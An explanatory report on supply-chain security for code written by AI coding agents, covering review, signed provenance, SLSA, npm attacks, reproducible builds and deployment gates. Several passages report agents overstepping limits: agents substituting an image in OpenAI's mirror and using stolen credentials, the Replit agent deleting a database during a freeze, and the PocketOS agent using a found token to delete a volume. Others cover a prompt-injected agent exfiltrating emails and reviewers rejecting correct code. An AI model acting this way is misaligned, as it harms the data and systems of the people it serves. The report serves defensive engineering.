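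A reviewer may share the author's blind spots, especially if both are the same model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The study is small, and Song had to discard some records of doubtful origin. Song also cites a 2025 comparison of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

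Using a different model as the reviewer can even make the results worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming problems and had a reviewer correct each solution without running it.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

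GPT-5.5 improved its own work but broke some of Claude's correct solutions. These were ordinary bugs in short programs, and the reviewer rewrote the code instead of commenting on it, so the figures don't apply directly to pull requests. They suggest that a team should test a particular pairing of coding and reviewing models on its own code before relying on it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models wrongly reject correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. If an AI reviewer can block a merge, someone has to handle its false alarms.

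The case for using AI reviewers alongside people is much stronger. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study of test writing in which models' errors clustered tightly while people's errors were widely spread. A person and a model are therefore less likely to miss the same thing than two copies of one model are. For example, if a model catches 60% of harmful changes, a person catches 50%, and their misses are unrelated, 20% get past both. The benefit disappears if the person stops checking changes after seeing that the model approved them.

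The invoice company can have an AI model, preferably not the one that wrote the code, comment on every pull request without letting it approve changes to the protected files. The comments cost little and will catch some mistakes, but they may not save much time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers handled more pull requests after their projects adopted Copilot's reviewer, partly because people submitted more.

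### How much reviewing is left for people

If 4.5% of the agent's 20 daily pull requests mix application and infrastructure files, the invoice team gets about one of these a day (0.9 on average). Some days will have none and others two or three. Adding the pull requests that change only infrastructure files brings the total to about two a day. The table assumes that a close review takes 30 minutes.

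| Changes that get a close review | Number a day | Time with one reviewer | Time with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed changes only | About 1 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| All infrastructure changes | About 2 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Every change | 20 | 10 hours | 20 hours |

Three pipeline owners can handle the first two rows. Neither row includes lockfile changes, which Soualhi and Suleiman don't count as infrastructure. If one pull request in ten adds a package, the package reviewer has another two to review each day. The remaining changes still need an ordinary review, but a developer who knows the invoice code can do it.

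Thirty minutes is only a guess, and the real times will vary a lot. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tend either to merge immediately or to go through many rounds of correction. In merged pull requests from 2025, agents generally changed fewer files than people did (Ogenrwot and Businge, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, 2026), which may make review a little quicker. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for code written by AI.

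The company can shorten reviews by refusing pull requests that aren't ready for review. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners, who mostly didn't object to AI-written changes as such. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond a passing test job, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. For a protected file, the agent's description should also list any new permission, credential, outside component or network address. The reviewer still has to check that list against the code, since the agent may have left something out.

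Closely reviewing every change would take ten hours a day, which is more than one person's full-time job, and SLSA's two-person rule would double that. In a team of five, each developer would spend two to four hours a day reading the agent's code. Most teams would start to skim and approve changes without thinking about them, though their review rule would still look strict. If the team can spare only two hours a day in total, that is enough for one reviewer to read four changes properly, so the team would need to limit the agent to four pull requests a day.

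Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the company fears. Rules based on file paths work well against an agent that errs or oversteps, because such an agent usually gains extra access by editing a file that grants it. They work less well against an agent that has a hidden aim or that an outsider has hijacked, because it can put harmful code in an ordinary invoice file, and that code will run in production after the release. A reviewer may still catch such code, as a maintainer did with the AISI agent's pull request, but probably won't after reviewing many other changes that day. An AI developer whose agents edit their own sandboxes and monitoring has good reason to review every change to those repositories closely and accept slower work.

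For the invoice company, close review of about two changes a day is the better use of people's time. The company can check whether reviewers are examining the changes carefully by looking at how long reviews take. If the pipeline owners regularly approve workflow changes within a minute or two of receiving them, the company should cut the number of pull requests before it adds another approver.

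## Recording and signing how an artifact was built

Code review controls which code enters the main branch, but it doesn't show that the image on the production servers came from that code. The release job could have built a different commit or loaded a tampered cache, or somebody could have replaced the image afterwards. To rule out these possibilities, the invoice team needs provenance, a record of which source, build system and instructions produced an artifact. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, so a signed provenance record is a provenance attestation.

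### What a provenance attestation contains

Suppose the team has merged the date-formatting package and the release job has built a new image. The table lists the five relevant parts of that image's attestation. The digests and commit identifiers in it are much shorter than real ones.

| Part | Entry for the invoice image | What the team can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact digest | The image's digest, 4f1c | Whether an image is the one the record describes |
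| Source commit | Commit 8a3d on the main branch | Whether the team reviewed and merged this code |
| Builder identity | A runner that GitHub hosts | Whether the build ran on a system the team trusts |
| Build instructions | The release workflow file and the settings for this run | Whether the usual release process produced the image |
| Signature | A signature, with a certificate naming the repository, workflow and branch | Which job signed the record, and whether anyone has changed it since |

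SLSA's format groups the middle three parts under two headings, one for how the build was set up and one for the particular run. It separates the settings a user supplied from those the build platform supplied, because an attacker could have chosen the user's settings.

The record is less reliable for packages. The documentation of a software library for this format, *package v1*, describes the list of build inputs as "best effort", even at SLSA's highest build level. The team should look up the source commit and read the lockfile saved there to find out which 600 dependencies went into the image. A file that a build script downloaded may not appear in either the list of inputs or the lockfile.

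A build record can have every field filled in and still be wrong. The software company VirtusLab notes in *Build Provenance and Attestations* that the facts come from several systems. For example, the artifact store holds the digest, and the pipeline platform records which source and builder it used. If a build script writes the record itself, the record is only as reliable as the script.

### How Sigstore and in-toto work

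Signing used to require a long-lived private key, which the pipeline had to store and an attacker could steal. Sigstore, an open-source signing service that npm uses for provenance, replaces that key with one that exists for a single job.

To sign the attestation, the release job requests the same kind of identity token from GitHub that trusted publishing uses, which lists the job's repository, workflow, branch and commit. It also creates a new pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking the signature. The job sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio confirms that GitHub issued the token and returns a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the job's details. The job signs the attestation, records the signature in a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key.

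The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone checks the image, but the log entry shows that the job signed the image while the certificate was valid. Because nobody can delete entries from the log without being detected, a project can also watch it for signatures in its name that don't match any of its releases.

Log entries reveal the names of repositories and workflows, which a company may want to keep private. GitHub therefore signs attestations for private repositories through a separate Sigstore service that doesn't write to the public log. If the invoice repository is private, the team can't watch the public log for misuse and should keep its own copy of every attestation.

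Sigstore establishes who signed a statement, and another open-source project, in-toto, provides the statement's structure. An in-toto statement attaches a claim to one or more digests. The claim can be provenance, a test result or a vulnerability scan. According to a guest post by in-toto's maintainers, summarised on SLSA's blog, in-toto also defines how to check several statements together. A project signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which outputs pass from one step to the next.

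The invoice team's plan could require that the protected test job tested commit 8a3d, that the release job built the same commit, and that the image entering deployment has the same digest as the image the build produced. If the release job had built a different commit, each statement might be valid by itself, but together they wouldn't meet the plan's requirements.

### Keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps

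A signature proves little if the code being built can produce it. The invoice company's release job runs build scripts and code from outside packages. If the job can request an identity token, any of that code can also request one and sign a statement. The certificate would still name the real repository and workflow, because Fulcio copies them from GitHub's token. But hostile code could put any digest in the statement, including that of an image built somewhere else.

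The company should therefore split the release job in two. A build job produces the image and has no permission to request identity tokens. A signing job, which runs nothing from the repository or its packages, receives the image, computes its digest and signs the record. The team can test this in a scratch repository by adding a build step that requests a token and checking that the request fails.

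An agent that can edit the release workflow could undo the split. On GitHub, developers can prevent this by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). They must then trust whoever controls the shared workflow. The invoice company could keep that workflow in a separate repository that only the three pipeline owners can change.

Even if the signing key is protected, a malicious package can still alter the image inside the build job. The signing job will then sign an accurate record of the altered image.

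SLSA includes this separation in its build levels, which are independent of its levels for source control. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025. Older articles may mention a fourth build level from an early version that graded source and builds together. The requirements below come from SLSA's *Build* page.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
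| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the build ran, which may be incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes, such as building the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | Changes made after the build |
| 3 | A platform that also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from build steps | Changes made during the build |

Anyone can forge a level 1 record. Forging a level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though according to SLSA the attack may be easy. At level 3, a forger would have to exploit a vulnerability, which is beyond the ability of most attackers. In practice, relying on a level 2 record means trusting every developer who can influence the pipeline, while relying on a level 3 record means trusting the platform.

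Level 3 suits the invoice company because the company doesn't fully trust one of its contributors, the agent. A level 2 record would be enough to detect a replaced image, but code written by the agent and run inside the release job might be able to falsify the record.

### Three bad images

Suppose the invoice team accepts an image only if it passes three checks. Its digest must match a record signed by the release workflow, the record must name the usual builder and build instructions, and the source commit must have reached the main branch through an approved pull request.

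In one case, somebody with access to the image store replaces the new image with a version that prints "TEST" on every invoice. The name stays the same, but the digest changes from 4f1c to b920, so the original record doesn't match the replacement. The person could write a new record, but couldn't sign it as the release workflow.

In another case, the agent has an unfinished tax calculation on a branch, and a developer runs the release workflow there to try it out. The resulting image is intact and its build record is genuine, but the source check rejects the image because the record lists the agent's branch and a commit that isn't part of the main branch. The image would have passed if the team had checked only that the record came from the right repository.

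The last case begins with a planted bug report that hijacks the agent. In a long change to the invoice templates, the agent adds code that copies customers' email addresses to an outside server. The reviewers miss the added code and approve the change, and the release job builds exactly what they approved.

| Case | Digest and signature | Builder and instructions | Source branch and commit |
|---|---|---|---|
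| Image altered after the build | Fails | No valid record to check | No valid record to check |
| Image built from an unreviewed branch | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Image built correctly from malicious reviewed code | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The entries in the third record are all true, but none describes what the code does. Adding signed evidence of the review, which SLSA's source requirements cover, would only confirm that people had approved the change. The team has to find malicious code like this through review, testing or unusual behaviour in production. The records then help with the clean-up by showing which images the release job built from commits containing it.

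### Malicious releases with valid provenance

A missing provenance record can expose an attack. According to the blog AutoDoc Security Notes, the attackers who compromised Axios in March 2026 published malicious versions by hand with a stolen token. Genuine Axios releases came from a pipeline and carried provenance, which the malicious versions lacked. A tool that required provenance for Axios would have rejected them.

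On May 11, attackers used the release pipeline itself to publish 84 malicious releases across 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. The releases carried a worm that spread to more than 170 packages. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from strangers' pull requests with the main repository's level of trust. The attackers used it to tamper with a cache that the release job later loaded, much as Khan had shown was possible at Cline. The attackers' code then took the release job's identity token and used it to publish the packages, bypassing the release workflow's conditions for publishing.

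The resulting records were validly signed and named the correct repository, workflow and branch, so they would have passed all three of the invoice team's checks. The TanStack attackers extracted a trusted publishing token and used it while the job was still running, although npm's documentation page *Trusted publishers* says these tokens "cannot be extracted or reused".

Several news reports said that the malicious packages met SLSA's build level 3. The SLSA project disputes this because npm's provenance reaches only level 2, which doesn't require isolated builds. It argues that a level 3 platform would have prevented the cache tampering. The project has an interest in defending its top level, but its specification does require level 3 platforms to stop one build from poisoning a cache that another uses, and to keep build steps from accessing the signing identity. Level 3 would not have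 fixed the unsafe workflow that let the attackers in.

The tests in TanStack's workflow found a problem, and both release runs failed, but the packages were already public. An alert for any package published during a failed run could have revealed the attack within minutes, but TanStack had none. It has since removed the unsafe trigger, pinned the outside components in its workflows, required phishing-resistant logins and added automatic checks of its workflow files.

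Three weeks later, an attacker published more than 30 malicious packages under Red Hat's name that stole credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that somebody used a maintainer's account to push a fake release workflow to temporary branches. The nine branches that BoostSecurity recovered each existed for one to 73 seconds. Branch protection kept the attacker out of the main branch, but npm's trusted publishing checks the repository and the workflow's filename, not the branch.

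This was the unreviewed-branch case from the table. The signed record for each package named the temporary branch, so a check on the branch could have rejected the packages, but nobody had set one up. The entries remain in the public log even though npm has removed the packages.

BoostSecurity published its findings while the attack was still under way. It inferred Red Hat's npm settings from which releases succeeded, and it could not confirm how the attacker got into the account. From outside, it could see only that the registry had been cleaned up. Removing packages from npm did not remove the code the attacker had planted on other branches of the repositories, some of which would run when a developer opened the branch in Claude Code.

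BoostSecurity recommends publishing only from a GitHub environment restricted to protected branches, and giving only the publishing job permission to request an identity token. Projects have to turn on the branch restriction themselves, and most never do. Anyone who installs the packages can also check that the branch in the build record is one the project uses for releases.

In September, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to a compromised npm package with valid provenance, according to *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026).

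### The flaw in npm's trusted publishing

In October 2026, the security company Bloom disclosed that npm could mistake one repository for another because it was checking only the repository's name. GitHub also gives every repository a number that stays the same when the owner renames the repository, and includes that number in its identity tokens.

If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could create one under the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and publish new versions of the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package. The release received a valid provenance record naming the impostor's repository, and that name matched the one npm had on file.

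More than 1,500 packages were exposed, with over a million combined downloads a month. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the repository must never have published the package to npm. Somebody had therefore set up a publishing arrangement for each exposed package, not used it, and left it pointing to an abandoned name. GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular names, and Bloom left those out of its count.

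The exposed packages averaged only several hundred downloads a month, so most were obscure. But Bloom estimates from its customers' data that coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting indirect dependencies. Zorz reports that Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

Bloom reported the problem on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on July 8 and did not answer six further messages. On October 2, GitHub announced that a new trusted-publishing arrangement expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it. The first successful release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub told Zorz that the change makes it less risky to rely on a name that may later pass to a new owner. GitHub didn't say whether it had tied older arrangements to permanent identities, so maintainers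 should check theirs and delete any they don't use.

The weakness was avoidable. In guidance for package registries last updated in May 2025, Larson warned that names can pass to new owners and advised registries to look up the permanent identifier for each name when a maintainer sets up trusted publishing. PyPI's checks include the permanent number of the account that owns the repository. BoostSecurity credits Tal Skverer with disclosing the general problem of reused names in February 2025.

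The invoice company doesn't publish to npm, but it could make the same mistake with its cloud provider. If it replaces the deployment credential with short-lived tokens, the provider's rule should identify the repository by its permanent number if the provider allows it.

### What the registries offer and how many projects use it

npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025 and made provenance automatic. In its announcement, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), GitHub said that every package published this way would include proof of its source and build. The npm documentation now lists exceptions. npm generates no provenance for packages built in private repositories or published through CircleCI, another pipeline service. A company that refused all packages without provenance would therefore turn away some that were published properly. It's more practical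 to record which packages normally have provenance and investigate when a new version doesn't.

Adoption figures are scarce and old. Larson reports that more than 13,000 PyPI projects had adopted trusted publishing since April 2023. PyPI hosted more than half a million projects by then, so adopters were a small minority, although popular packages may have adopted it more often. The figure does not measure how many users check the records, and the lack of checking was the problem in the Red Hat case.

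npm's staged publishing holds each release until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a maintainer can approve a release only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. A package can also have several publishing arrangements with different permissions, so a nightly job could be allowed to stage releases but not to make them public.

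npm describes staged publishing, with ordinary tokens turned off, as the strongest protection it offers. BoostSecurity believes it would have stopped the automated releases in the Red Hat attack. It would probably have stopped TanStack's too, since the stolen token could not have approved anything. The cost is that somebody has to be available for every release, and a maintainer who expects a release at that moment may approve a bad one without looking. Staged publishing is also optional, and projects that choose it are likely to be the more careful ones already.

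| Incident | Provenance on the malicious release | A check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, March 2026 | None | Requiring provenance from a package that normally has it |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Valid | An alert for releases from failed runs |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | Valid | The branch named in the record |
| Bloom's demonstration of the npm flaw, 2026 | Valid | The repository's permanent number |

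### Rebuilding the image to check the builder

All these checks depend on the builder having recorded the truth. Although SLSA wrote of an early version of its format that "there is no option but to trust the builder," someone who has the source can build it again somewhere else and compare the results.

The comparison only works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and instructions always produce the same bytes. Many builds aren't, because they write the current time into a file, include the name of the folder they ran in, or pack files in whatever order the disk returns them. Programs that run tasks in parallel may also write their results in a different order each time. To fix this, developers can take the date from the source commit, sort the files, and pin the compiler and other tools as strictly as the packages.

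Suppose the invoice team makes its build reproducible. A separate machine builds an image from commit 8a3d using the same release instructions. If its digest is also 4f1c, the two images are identical, and the original builder added nothing that the rebuild didn't also add. If the digest is different, at least one byte differs. The digest doesn't show whether the cause is a timestamp or code that steals data, so the team has to unpack both images and compare them file by file.

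Rebuilding a package would catch an attack like the one on TanStack, because a rebuild without the poisoned cache would have produced clean packages whose digests didn't match the published ones. According to SLSA, users who install the rebuilt copy are also protected if the original pipeline was compromised. Google's OSS Rebuild project, which started in 2025, rebuilds packages from npm, PyPI and Rust's registry and publishes its own provenance for them.

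A rebuild is useful only if it is independent of the original build. If the invoice team's second machine loads the same cache or installs the same tampered package from the same mirror, it will reproduce the fault and the digests will match. Rebuilding also doesn't help with the third case in the earlier table, because malicious code that reviewers approved produces the same malicious image again.

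In one of the largest measurements of reproducibility, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt about 710,000 packages from nixpkgs, a collection of open-source software with unusually strict control over build inputs. More than 99% could still be built. Between 69% and 91% matched the original build exactly, depending on the age of the snapshot, and newer snapshots generally had higher rates. Build dates accounted for about 15% of the mismatches.

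Those snapshots date from 2017 to 2023, and rates elsewhere may be quite different. But even at 91%, 54 of 600 rebuilt packages wouldn't match, almost all for harmless reasons, and nobody at the invoice company has time to investigate them all. The company can start with its own image, whose build it controls, and rebuild each day's releases that night. This doubles the machine time for those builds, but someone needs to investigate only when the digests differ.

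### When both builds use the same bad compiler

A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Two independent machines will produce the same tampered program if they both use a compiler that tampers with it in the same way. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed that such a compiler need not leave any trace in source code.

Thompson described a compiler that recognises the source of the Unix login program and adds a secret way in. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice that, so the compiler also recognises its own source and inserts both tricks whenever it compiles a new version of itself. After building this compiler once, its author can delete the tricks from the source, and compiling the clean source with the bad compiler will still produce a bad compiler. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect people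 from code they didn't entirely create themselves.

David A. Wheeler addressed this problem with diverse double-compiling, a method he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler, preferably one with a separate history, to check the suspect one.

The tester first compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting program will have different bytes from the suspect compiler, because different compilers produce different machine code, but it should behave as the source specifies. The tester then uses this program to compile the same source. Separately, the tester compiles that source with the suspect compiler.

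If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the last two steps use programs that behave identically on the same source, so their outputs should match byte for byte. If it secretly inserts code when compiling itself, that code appears in its output but not in the other. The second compiler can be untrustworthy in other ways, as long as it doesn't insert matching code, which is much easier to believe of a compiler written by other people for other purposes.

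Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including GCC, which builds much of the world's open-source software. The compiler's output has to be reproducible, or the comparison will fail even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to check that source for malicious code.

The invoice company can reasonably leave this work to the people who maintain its compilers. It should still pin the compiler by digest and treat any change to the compiler as a change to the build instructions, which requires a pipeline owner's approval. An AI developer whose agents modify its compilers or build tools has more reason to do the full test, because one bad merge could affect everything it builds afterwards, including the next version of those tools.

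## Checking artifacts and limiting deployment scripts

The invoice image now has a digest and a signed build record, but according to SLSA, "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it." The last chance to inspect the record is when the deploy workflow sends the production servers a request to start the image.

The company can't leave this inspection to an agent. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked agents to install six research programs. Most copies of the programs came with signatures, build records or other evidence of origin. In 1,920 trials with three models, the agents looked at this evidence only nine times before installing and never ran a command to verify it. Asking for approval before each command didn't help, and neither did using the most capable model in a smaller set of runs. The trials tested installations rather than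 deployments, but they suggest that the software that starts the image should do the check.

### The order of checks

The deploy job should request the image by its digest. Anyone with write access to the image store can point a name such as "invoice:latest" at a different image, so servers that fetch by name may not get the one the gate checked. With a digest, each server can confirm that it received the image the gate checked.

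A matching digest doesn't show that the image is good, because somebody may have requested a bad one. The gate therefore verifies the build record's signature, confirms that the record lists the same digest, and compares the builder, repository and source commit with the company's policy. SLSA advises rejecting a record that contains build settings the policy doesn't cover.

If the gate can't complete a check, it has to refuse the image. Otherwise an attacker who couldn't forge a record could delete it and still get the image through. The same rule means that a missing record or an unreachable service can delay an urgent fix. The company's own copies of its records make such delays less likely.

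*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured how often a similar rule blocks package versions. The rule, an option in the package manager pnpm, refuses a version that has weaker publishing evidence than an earlier one. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages (1.6%) and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. A single security fix that its maintainers had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. Of 4,516 public repositories that had turned the rule on, 994 had made an exception for that fix. The invoice company controls how its own image is built, so it should see fewer false refusals. For outside images without usable records, it can have a person approve one exact digest.

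An old image can pass every check and still have a flaw that the company has since fixed. The policy should therefore allow only the last few releases.

The check also has to happen where the artifact is used. A check in the pipeline that built the artifact can catch a mistake, but it can't detect a later substitution. *Verified Builds*, a guide to signing, overstates this limit by saying that such a check "proves nothing". According to SLSA, a check inside a package registry likewise doesn't protect users if someone compromises the registry.

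### Where to keep the policy

If the policy were in the invoice repository, the agent could add its own branch to the list of approved sources in the same pull request as its code. The company should keep the policy in the separate repository that holds its signing workflow, and require two pipeline owners to approve any change.

The gate has to run outside the deploy workflow too, because an agent that can edit the workflow could remove the step that calls the gate. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in 2024, describes a way to enforce this. Borg, the system that runs Google's services, gives a job the identity it needs to reach other services only if the job meets its service's policy. Policy changes and the settings supplied at deployment go through code review like any other change. The settings need review because a deploy script could start a genuine image with unsafe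 ones.

Google also checks running jobs against the current policy at least once a day. If the invoice team learns that a package is malicious, it can remove the affected images from the policy, and a daily check will find any servers still running them. Google's check notifies the service's owners but doesn't stop the job, so someone has to act on the notice.

A policy can also require evidence from several independent systems. In Google Cloud's example, an image needs a central build, a vulnerability scan and approval from testers, so an attacker who controls only the scanner still can't get the image through. This helps against an agent only if the agent can't change all three.

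### Testing the gate on OpenAI's substituted image

The container image that an agent substituted in OpenAI's package mirror is a good test case for this gate. OpenAI found no workload that ran the substitute, so the results below are inferences from how the attack worked.

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Test system requests the trusted image by its digest | Rejects the substitute, because its contents have a different digest |
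| Test system requests the image by name, then verifies a signed build record | Rejects the substitute, unless the agent can sign as a trusted builder |
| Test system compares the builder and source with policy | Rejects a record that the agent signed under its own identity |
| The original registry checks the image at upload | Misses the substitution, which happened later in the mirror |
| The mirror checks the images it stores | Unreliable, because agents took control of the mirror on other occasions |

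The digest check would have been the simplest remedy. It doesn't require the publisher to sign the image, and many benchmark images may be unsigned. As with the lockfile, the agent must not be able to change the expected digest.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 5.3 out of 10, which gave little indication of this danger. A team that patches the most severe flaws first might have left this one for later, so it helps to have a gate that works even when the mirror is vulnerable.

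An image gate doesn't cover changes made directly to cloud infrastructure. On July 19, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud environment, potentially exposing some internal systems to internet traffic. They didn't need to deploy an image to do this. OpenAI later added controls that prevent the creation of such entry points.

### How many organisations check signatures

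The available figures suggest that many organisations don't check images consistently, but none measures how many organisations refuse an image that fails the check. Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of downloads from its public image registry used its older signature system. That system was optional, and Docker notes that ordinary downloads never used it. The figure also doesn't count use of the newer tools that some teams had moved to.

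In a survey by the software company Red Hat, roughly half of organisations had adopted image signing and verification. That figure combines two practices, and organisations that have adopted them may not apply them to every deployment. DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security 2026* found that only 12% of respondents always sign their container images, but this figure does not measure verification. Both companies sell security products.

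### Accidents with production access

Several agents have deleted data or interrupted services without deploying a bad image, because they could act on production directly. Some misjudged what an action would do, while others did something their users had not asked for or had forbidden.

The clearest case of error comes from DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes asking Claude Code to clean up cloud resources. The agent proposed removing everything at once with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes infrastructure from written definitions. Grigorev let it continue because he thought this would affect only some newly created resources, but it destroyed the whole production infrastructure, including the database. The agent had announced what it was about to do, so the last control to fail was Grigorev's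 review. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recovered and now uses additional guardrails.

An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 is harder to classify. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says it affected one cost-tracking service in one region. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The two accounts are compatible, because excessive permissions can let an agent's poor choice take effect. Neither shows that Kiro acted against an instruction. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

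A July 2025 case involving Replit's coding agent is a clearer example of overstepping. Fortune (2025) reports that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent during a freeze meant to prevent any change to production. According to Lemkin, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. If his account is right, the freeze depended on the agent's obedience, because the agent still had access to delete the data.

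In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and reports a 30-hour outage. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post from PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume.

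The PocketOS agent overstepped when it used a credential it had found to make a deletion nobody had requested. It may also have made a mistake. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the agent's explanation that it had guessed instead of verifying and didn't understand how storage worked across environments. An agent's explanation after the event is weak evidence, but the task did concern a test environment, which is consistent with a mistake.

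Two of Railway's controls failed. The token gave access to the user's whole account, although narrower tokens existed. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both dashboard and API deletions, and to backups.

### Treating deployment scripts as privileged code

The invoice company needs separate credentials for proposing and deploying changes. The agent's credential should only let it open a pull request. The deploy job's credential should let it replace the running image but not delete the database or its backups. Deletion needs a third credential, which a person activates for one task. No production credential should be on a machine where an agent works, since agents search for credentials when they get stuck.

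An approver has to see the specific changes. Grigorev would have learned nothing about his database from a request to "clean up unused resources". A job with read-only access can list every resource the script would create, alter or delete. A person approves that list, and the deploy job makes only those changes. If production changes in the meantime, the read-only job has to make a new list.

A person should have to approve any action that the company can't easily reverse, such as deleting data, restructuring a database or widening a permission. The cloud provider must enforce this rule in its API as well as on its website. Railway's website already let users review infrastructure changes before applying them, but the PocketOS agent bypassed the website.

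A second model can also review risky actions. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines actions that need elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records of the summer's attacks, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A deletion in production should still require a person's approval in addition to this review.

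### Staged release and rollback

Releasing a new image to a few machines first limits the damage from an ordinary fault. Suppose the invoice service has 20 servers that together produce 2,000 invoices an hour. If a fault made every total wrong and the team noticed after 30 minutes, it would spoil 1,000 invoices with the image on all the servers, but 50 with the image on only one.

Staged releases often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one invoice in 1,000, there is only about a 5% chance that it will appear in 50 invoices. Malicious code may also wait until the release is complete. Deleting a shared database affects every server at once, so a staged release wouldn't have helped PocketOS.

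The limit also has to apply to manual changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week in March. Amazon says only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error have "broader impact than it should have". Amazon has since updated its internal guidance. A platform that enforces a gradual rollout, whatever the deploy script specifies, would limit the impact of such errors.

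Rollback means returning to an earlier image, and it doesn't restore data. The company should identify the earlier image by digest and pass it through the gate too. If a new release removes a database column, the previous image may no longer work. The team can avoid this by first releasing code that doesn't use the column, then removing the column several days later. It should practise a rollback every month and restore a backup to a separate machine, because it can't depend on either until someone has tried it.

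### Emergency access

Sometimes the gate breaks, or a fix can't wait for the normal process. Google lets developers override its gate in an emergency if they submit a justification. The system logs the job, keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

The invoice company can copy this and make the emergency permission expire after an hour. Using the permission should require a person with a physical security key, since an agent can easily write a convincing justification. The next working day, someone other than the person who used it should review what happened and replace any image that bypassed the checks.

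### When an agent may deploy without approval

Automatic deployment gets fixes to customers sooner and avoids mistakes that people make when they repeat steps by hand. An agent could also notice a fault and roll back while engineers are asleep. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though it sells such tools and gave no figures. Human involvement didn't prevent several of these accidents. Grigorev let the deletion run, and in the March outage an engineer acted on the bad advice.

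Suppose the invoice company deploys 1,000 times a year and each approval takes five minutes, for a total of 83 hours. If one deployment in 200 has a fault that an approver would notice, the approvals catch five faults a year, which is almost 17 hours of work for each fault. Waiting for the approver may be a bigger problem than the time spent on approvals, for instance when a security fix is ready at 6 p.m. and nobody looks at it until morning.

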